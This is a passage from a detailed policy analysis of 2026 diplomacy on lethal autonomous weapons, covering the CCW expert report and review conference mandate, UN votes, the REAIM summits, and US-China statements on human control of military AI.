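Without the word "nominal", a government could argue that any click by an operator counts as intervention and takes the weapon outside the definition. The exclusion for weapons whose users determine the target may limit this argument, because an operator who approves whatever target appears on the screen does not clearly determine it.

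The chair also removed the word "identify", then restored it in his January 2026 draft. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers thought the word would narrow the definition. For example, a weapon that fires at anything warm selects and engages a target but arguably does not identify it. The chair added a subparagraph to address the objection, but this did not satisfy everyone.

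South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", according to a United Nations transcript, hoping the phrase would add certainty and help with accountability. In a definition it could do the opposite, because a weapon that often mistook ambulances for troop carriers could fall outside the rules for failing to positively identify its targets. A requirement for positive identification would be more useful among the control measures.

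China has long argued that the talks should cover only lethal systems, and it gained a reference in the final definition to weapons that can cause death. It had opposed including "the moment of engagement" in the exclusion, but joined the consensus even though the phrase went in. Under that wording, a munition that waits beside a bridge for one known command vehicle seems to count as a LAWS, because its users chose the vehicle but not the moment.

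#### Prohibition

France and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the report differently. At a preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, the French delegate said it contained "clear prohibitions", according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC wrote in a paper for the November conference that states had not agreed on the substance of any prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed general principles of international humanitarian law. Both descriptions can be accurate if the report prohibits only what the law already forbids.

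The ICRC's version is more useful to a commander who wants to know what has changed. The ICRC noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not reach the final text. The text also omitted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Holy See and Sri Lanka had requested again on 31 August. The report's position on prohibitions therefore matched the initial position of Russia and the United States.

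The drafts had also contained an exception that, according to Acheson, would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons "for the purposes of training and the development of countermeasures". The chair had taken the idea from the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Observers objected that he had left out that treaty's reporting duties, and that the draft would let states keep weapons that IHL forbids. The exception would have moved the text closer to China's 2018 proposal, which would have banned only the use of such weapons.

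#### Control

The United States gained most on control. It had called the clause on learning in use "problematic", and the clause was removed. It had also wanted to require the ability to stop a weapon only "to the extent feasible", and the report uses a similar qualification. The December draft would have required at least a timer on the twenty jammed munitions in the earlier example. Under the final wording, a commander could claim that no means of stopping them was feasible, though this would rarely convince anyone because a timer is so simple.

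Russia also had reasons to be content. The chair and the American delegate summarised the result in September 2026 by referring to control and human judgment without the adjective "context-appropriate", to which Russia had objected. The Italian delegate added that people may exercise control "directly or indirectly", as Russia has argued since 2018. According to Acheson, some participants complained in January that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the draft. Russia opposes all three as legal standards, though this does not prove that it had the language removed.

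The African parties sided with Pakistan in the dispute over word order. They wanted human judgment to come first because it should precede and inform control, but Britain's preferred order prevailed.

China was less successful on this point too. It had asked the group to keep only the limit on types of target, but under the report, states should also set suitable limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation.

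#### Accountability

The report repeats the 2019 principle that humans cannot transfer responsibility to machines. It does not settle who would be accountable if a munition hit an ambulance by mistake, and France listed the practical side of accountability among the subjects still missing. France and the United States also agreed that the group had not resolved when a state must review a modified weapon again, which matters for an army that changes its drones every few weeks.

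Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Løvold blames the United States and Russia for what he calls a heavily watered-down report. The chair called it "a monumental result" and noted that no delegation had got its preferred outcome. For the first time, however, all parties, including Russia, China and the United States, had accepted a common description of these weapons.

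### Rival plans for the next mandate

The group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, due in November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what should happen next, for which there were three competing plans.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the shortest timetable. They argued that negotiators could settle the remaining points while drafting a protocol, instead of repeating old discussions first. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October that allowed an extra year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

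The United States proposed a non-binding document in a paper of 4 November. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also wrote that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
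| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's chair-designate | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American case for flexibility has merit, because software changes faster than treaties do and a protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. But states can also easily abandon a text that is easy to revise, and a five-year timetable is slow if the main advantage of such a text is supposed to be speed.

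Russia offered no comparable plan at the preparatory meeting in September. It supported a new mandate and promised to work constructively, but said the group "should remain a forum for discussions". India also wanted more time to deliberate, but Panama questioned whether more talks without a negotiating mandate were worth the cost. It proposed limiting the meetings to five days a year if the parties merely renewed the old mandate.

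### The Seventh Review Conference

#### The dispute over observers

The conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights. Arete News reports that Russia stalled the talks over this issue. Observers such as the ICRC and campaign groups cannot block a decision, but they comment on drafts and tell the public what governments say.

Russia had raised a similar matter in August, when its delegate accepted the expert group's rules of procedure on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would not politicise the work or accuse states. He warned that Russia's acceptance would be "null and void" if they did. He added that the arrangement applied only to that session and set no precedent, so the November conference had to settle the question again.

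According to the Japanese summary of the United Nations final document, the parties to the convention adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure. They also dropped the introductory part of their final declaration and could not formally review how the convention was working. They did agree on a decision about autonomous weapons, because no government objected to its last version.

#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

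Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. He writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of his details come from delegates' remarks in the hallways. His sequence is nevertheless specific:

1. Early in the week a clear majority backed Peru's plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline.
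2. By Thursday evening the key passages were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law and develop new rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
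4. That night the treaty's supporters gave up the certainty of a protocol, accepting first a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol" and then the mixture without the presumption.
5. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text had "elaborate" instead, and the other phrase had gone.

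The second objection was odd, because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Russia's position explains it: Russia holds that existing law is sufficient, and a mandate that promised prohibitions would have assumed otherwise. Without the phrase, delegations can still propose a ban in 2027, but opponents can now argue that the mandate does not call for one.

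The new mandate uses the verb "elaborate", as the 2021 mandate did, but the group must now write an instrument, not just possible measures or elements of one. It must specify how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems, set out measures that help states comply, and consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. It must then recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group will work by consensus and report to the parties in 2028.

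### What Russia, the United States and China did

Russia and the United States obstructed different things, though headlines name them together. The United States wanted the group to produce a document, as long as it was voluntary. In September it had suggested subgroups for technical and legal questions and exchanges of national practice, which would make sense only if it expected the work to produce a result. It also accepted a shorter mandate than it had proposed in return for leaving the legal form open.

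Russia objected to the process at nearly every stage. It blocked the agenda, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations "of any kind". Delegates in the hallways suspected that this was a convenient reason to refuse, though it may have been true. Jurist also reports that Russia raised procedural objections during the conference and cited its 2024 working paper. In Løvold's account of the last hours, Russia is the only state that rejects a specific phrase.

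The United States' paper of 4 November argued directly against a treaty, so it might not have accepted one even if Russia had given way. Because Russia refused, American diplomats did not have to veto a protocol alone.

Russia's conduct may also have spared China a choice. At the preparatory meeting in September, the Chinese delegate supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and expected the conference to reach a mutually acceptable mandate "through consensus-based negotiations". Here "negotiations" refers to talks about the mandate, so the statement is not a call for a treaty.

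The campaigners' count of supporters is also easy to misread. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, whereas Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. China could fit Jurist's broader description, because it favours a treaty "when the conditions are mature", but that would not make it a supporter of negotiations in November 2026. Løvold blames only Russia and the United States, which is evidence that China did not lead the resistance, but not that it would have voted for a protocol.

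### European reluctance

Neither Løvold nor Jurist names any European government except Russia's as an opponent of a binding text, but several did not join other states' calls for negotiations. In 2025 Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom joined the United States in sponsoring draft articles based on existing law. None of the six is among the 44 states behind the November 2025 paper or the 39 parties for which Brazil spoke on 31 August 2026, when it called the draft a basis for negotiations.

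Governments stay off joint statements for many reasons, so absence from a list is weak evidence of opposition. Britain's own words are somewhat better evidence. In September it asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and for meaningful progress within the convention, but not for a treaty or negotiations.

The governments that wanted negotiations were also prepared to compromise. France said it could accept a negotiating mandate but recognised that others might not, and offered to look for wording that everyone could support. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. This flexibility kept the talks going and made it easier for Russia to hold out for a weaker text.

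### Two verdicts on the mandate

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that people could find it disappointing, because Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026, according to ABC News. Thöni called it a "significant step forward".

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were only delaying the problem by two years. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

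The parties endorsed a shared definition and a list of control measures, and the group now has a deadline for turning them into an instrument, so "empty" is too strong a description. But the expert group achieved most of this in September. In November governments decided only to continue the work, although a majority had asked for more.

Losing the word "negotiate" may also matter less than its supporters feared. The version on the screen at two o'clock would have had the group negotiate by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still have blocked the result in 2028. A negotiating mandate would have made a refusal more conspicuous, because a government that agrees to negotiate a text has to explain why it then rejects the result. Under the adopted mandate, a state can help write the instrument for two years and then decline to recommend that it become law.

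Supporters of a treaty have another route within the convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties, at least 65 of 128, agrees (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). States outside the convention could also attend. Panama suggested exploring the option in September. This route would prevent one government from stopping negotiations before they began. One government might still be able to block the result, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980.

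## Understandings reached outside the Geneva talks

Governments frustrated by the consensus rule in Geneva can seek agreement in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, at summits where willing states sign a declaration, or in private talks between two rivals. Russia has opposed the majority votes and the summits, where it has no veto. China usually abstains in the Assembly and has attended summits without signing their declarations, but it has discussed human control directly with the United States.

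### Four years of votes in the General Assembly

Since 2023 the UN General Assembly has voted every year on an Austrian-led resolution about lethal autonomous weapons. In the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly, 164 states voted in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In 2026 the figure was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

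The resolutions are not binding, but they can start diplomatic work. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one set up two days of consultations in New York. The 2025 resolution urged the Geneva group to finish its elements with a view to negotiations.

Russia voted against all three. In June 2026 it argued that topics for dialogue on military AI should come only from documents that every state supports. It named the 2023 and 2024 resolutions among those that fail this test, which they do partly because Russia voted against them. Under this rule, any state could remove a subject from discussion by opposing a resolution about it, which would impose consensus on a body that decides by majority.

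Russia also objects to the cost of a new working group while the UN is short of cash, and to duplicating the work in Geneva. Duplication does burden small delegations. But more than 60 UN members do not belong to the CCW. They can attend the Geneva talks but have no part in the decisions, whereas they can vote in the General Assembly.

China abstained in 2023, seems to have voted for the milder 2024 text, and abstained again in 2025. This pattern fits its stated position that states should agree on definition and scope before they negotiate, since the 2025 resolution pointed towards negotiations before they had agreed on either.

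The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. Both the text and the American president had changed by then, and the votes alone do not show which change mattered more. The 2026 total does not show how the three countries voted, but Russia and the United States were both resisting a treaty mandate in Geneva a few weeks later.

A large majority for a resolution is weaker evidence of support for a treaty than it seems. A government commits itself to little by voting for a text that expresses concern and asks for more work, and only 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

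In 2024 the Netherlands and South Korea started a second process in the Assembly, on military AI in general. Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against that year's resolution. Russia nevertheless sent a long paper to the consultations that followed in June 2026, in which it wrote that it did not object in general to multilateral dialogue on military AI.

### The summits on responsible military AI

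The Netherlands and South Korea founded the summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a brief call to action. The organisers had not invited Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", but China did not.

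The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and that this time the United States, like China, did not sign.

China has not published a detailed reason for either refusal. In 2024 its foreign ministry said it would stay open and constructive. At the 2026 summit its delegate, Li Chijiang, called for standards "based on broad consensus" and for the UN to play its due role, which implies that China thinks a declaration by only some participants is the wrong way to set them.

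Geopolitechs summarises a fuller explanation of the 2026 refusal by Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use". It also saw nothing in the text to offset the lead of countries that had started early, and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China was catching up fast and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. Jin also named two obstacles that China shared with the United States. The first is that nobody can easily verify compliance with rules about secret military software, so each side fears that the other will cheat. The second is that the declaration was too general to deal with concrete risks such as autonomous weapons.

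A journalist gave these reasons, but *Beijing Daily* belongs to the city's Communist Party committee and is unlikely to print an explanation that the leadership dislikes. The reasons also conflict, since a text too general to have practical force would hardly keep China from developing weapons. Vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because China endorsed the 2023 call to action, which was also vague. The worry about catching up is more convincing. The Seoul document was more specific than its predecessor, and a country that is behind has more to lose from specific commitments, even voluntary ones, if its rivals can later quote them.

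Russia objects to the format of the summits. It calls them "destructive" and says they are meant to replace real talks between governments. In its view, a few states work out standards "within a narrow circle" and then impose them on everyone else as "ready-made solutions". Its complaint about the word "responsible" is part of the same argument. The charge had some basis in 2023, when the hosts left Russia out and the United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, both signed. It is much weaker now, because neither signed the latest declaration and the 35 governments that did are in no position to impose a standard on Russia without them.

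### The American declaration and the Disarmament Commission

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not.

The declaration is not binding and covers all military AI, including decision support software. Endorsing states agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and train personnel not to defer too readily to the machine. They also agree to test systems for well-defined uses and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration places military AI within a responsible human chain of command but does not require a person to approve or watch each attack.

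Much of this is close to what Russia recommends. Its eight methods of control include testing, training and deactivation, and it praises legal reviews. A Russian official could endorse most of the declaration's measures without changing Russian policy, which suggests that Russia objects mainly to who wrote the text and who might judge compliance. Russia can point out that the United States drafted the declaration and invited others to join, rather than negotiating it with them.

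Russia would rather discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, which it calls "ideally suited". Every UN member belongs to the commission, which debates general questions of arms control and makes recommendations. For autonomous weapons, Russia wants to keep the Geneva expert group. It opposes adding the subject to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body in Geneva, because the conference's members have been unable to agree on a programme of work.

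That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the commission, which works by consensus too. In 2017 the commission adopted recommendations for the first time in 18 years, and its recommendations are only advisory. Russia's preferred forum is therefore more inclusive than a REAIM summit and much less likely to produce anything that would constrain Russia.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

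The United States and China reached their clearest understanding on human control in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account of the meeting recorded the same commitment.

The sentence works because it covers only one decision, whether to order a nuclear strike. Only a handful of people in each country can give that order, and neither leadership wants to share that power with a machine. Each can therefore make the promise without giving anything up, and has some reason to believe the other. The first version of the American declaration had already contained a similar clause, which the United States dropped from the revised text in 2023.

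The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. A president who has ten minutes to act on a false alarm from an AI system would still count as in control under the Lima sentence. The promise also has no means of verification, and it does not include Russia, which has more nuclear warheads than China.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

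Under President Trump, the American and Chinese governments have talked about AI more often but less precisely. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited the White House in September, the American side added a channel for reporting incidents. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the last days of the CCW conference.

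The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result in a CNBC television interview. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes his remarks. Bessent used the Trump administration's current term for AI, "super intelligence", or "SI". He said both presidents had accepted that humans must "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

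The Chinese account is different. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen coordination against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement, and does not mention military use. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report includes the same sentence and says Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy, but it reports no pledge about military decisions.

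| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on super intelligence and a channel for incidents | "AI must be kept under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No "major military operation" without a human involved | AI should always remain "under human control" |

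Xi's sentence may not be about weapons. He linked human control to safety risks, which suggests he was using the term as the Party journal *Qiushi* does, to mean that AI must not escape the limits its makers set. In September, according to CCTV, he had similarly spoken of keeping human *guankong* (roughly, management and control) over AI technology. Bessent was talking about who decides on an attack. Both men could be describing the same conversation honestly but mean different kinds of control.

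It is also possible that Xi agreed to what Bessent described and Beijing chose not to publish it. Bessent had little reason to invent a commitment that China could deny the next day. But China published the Lima sentence, so its silence this time suggests the two sides had not settled on a text. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

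Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, it leaves most of the dispute about autonomous weapons open:

- "Major" has no definition. An invasion is a major military action and one loitering munition hitting one truck is not, but a swarm that attacks a naval base could be either. Small actions can also start large wars. A drone boat that sinks a coastguard vessel near Taiwan would be a minor operation with major consequences.
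- "Involved" is weaker than "in control". A person who selects every target is involved, and so is one who presses a button when prompted.
- "Launched" puts the human at the start. A general could order an offensive in which thousands of drones then choose their own targets. In the earlier example of the twenty jammed munitions, a commander launched the attack, so it would comply.
- "Super intelligence" may not describe the weapons in question. A munition that runs a fixed recognition program is autonomous under the Red Cross's definition, but it is not very intelligent.

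"Any military decisions" is much broader than "major military actions". Taken literally, it would cover command software and every engagement by an autonomous weapon, which is more than any text in Geneva requires. The narrower reading is far more likely, because the broader one would mean that the United States had promised China something it has refused to promise the expert group, where it rejects even the term "human control".

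Writing before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026) noted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the incident channel are not arms control because they have no enforcement or verification. She compared them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that rivals take to be less opaque and lower the risk of accidental escalation. By this standard, the channel could be more useful than the pledge. If an American drone lost its link and attacked a Chinese ship, a quick and credible message that nobody had ordered the attack might prevent retaliation. The two governments would first have to agree that a stray drone counts as an AI incident.

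The two governments have opportunities to be more precise. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written sentence on military AI in both countries' accounts would be firmer evidence than Bessent's interview.

### A treaty without the major military powers

Supporters of a treaty could also proceed without the agreement of the powers that object. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres asked the November conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The mandate the conference adopted leaves open whether to do so, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A group of willing states could call its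 own conference, as Canada did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and Norway for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

A treaty negotiated outside Geneva would not need Russian or American consent, so it could restore what the Geneva text lost, such as the ban on unpredictable weapons, and add the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It could also forbid companies in member states to supply parts for prohibited weapons, which would affect non-members that import those parts. A treaty can also change how states outside it behave. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine ban, but its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and open trade in mines has almost ended.

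The mine ban also provides the best argument against a ban on autonomous weapons. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. States will not give up a weapon for long if a stronger enemy nearby has kept it. Ukraine, which depends on drones to hold its front, would be very unlikely to join a ban on autonomous weapons that Russia refused. Such a ban might then bind mostly countries that have no autonomous weapons and no plans to build them.

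Stigma would also be harder to create than for mines. A mine is recognisable in a photograph, and a victim's injuries show what caused them. Two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for an operator's approval. Without access to the code or a confession, campaigners would struggle to show that anyone had used the forbidden version.

A separate treaty could also damage the Geneva talks. Diplomats have limited time, and the most committed states would have less reason to bargain over a weaker text once they had their own. Russia reasonably warns that rival forums fragment the work, but its own refusals are the main reason anyone is considering another forum. The prospect of an outside treaty may be most useful before anyone starts negotiating one, because it gives the United States and Russia a reason to prefer a Geneva text that they can influence.

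The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 shows how Russia and China might respond to a treaty on autonomous weapons agreed outside the Geneva talks. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the arms trade treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and within a week its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, and Russia has never joined. China acceded in 2020, the year after Trump announced that the United States would not ratify, and so could present itself as more responsible than the United States. China might do the same with a treaty on autonomous weapons, provided that the definition excluded its own programmes.
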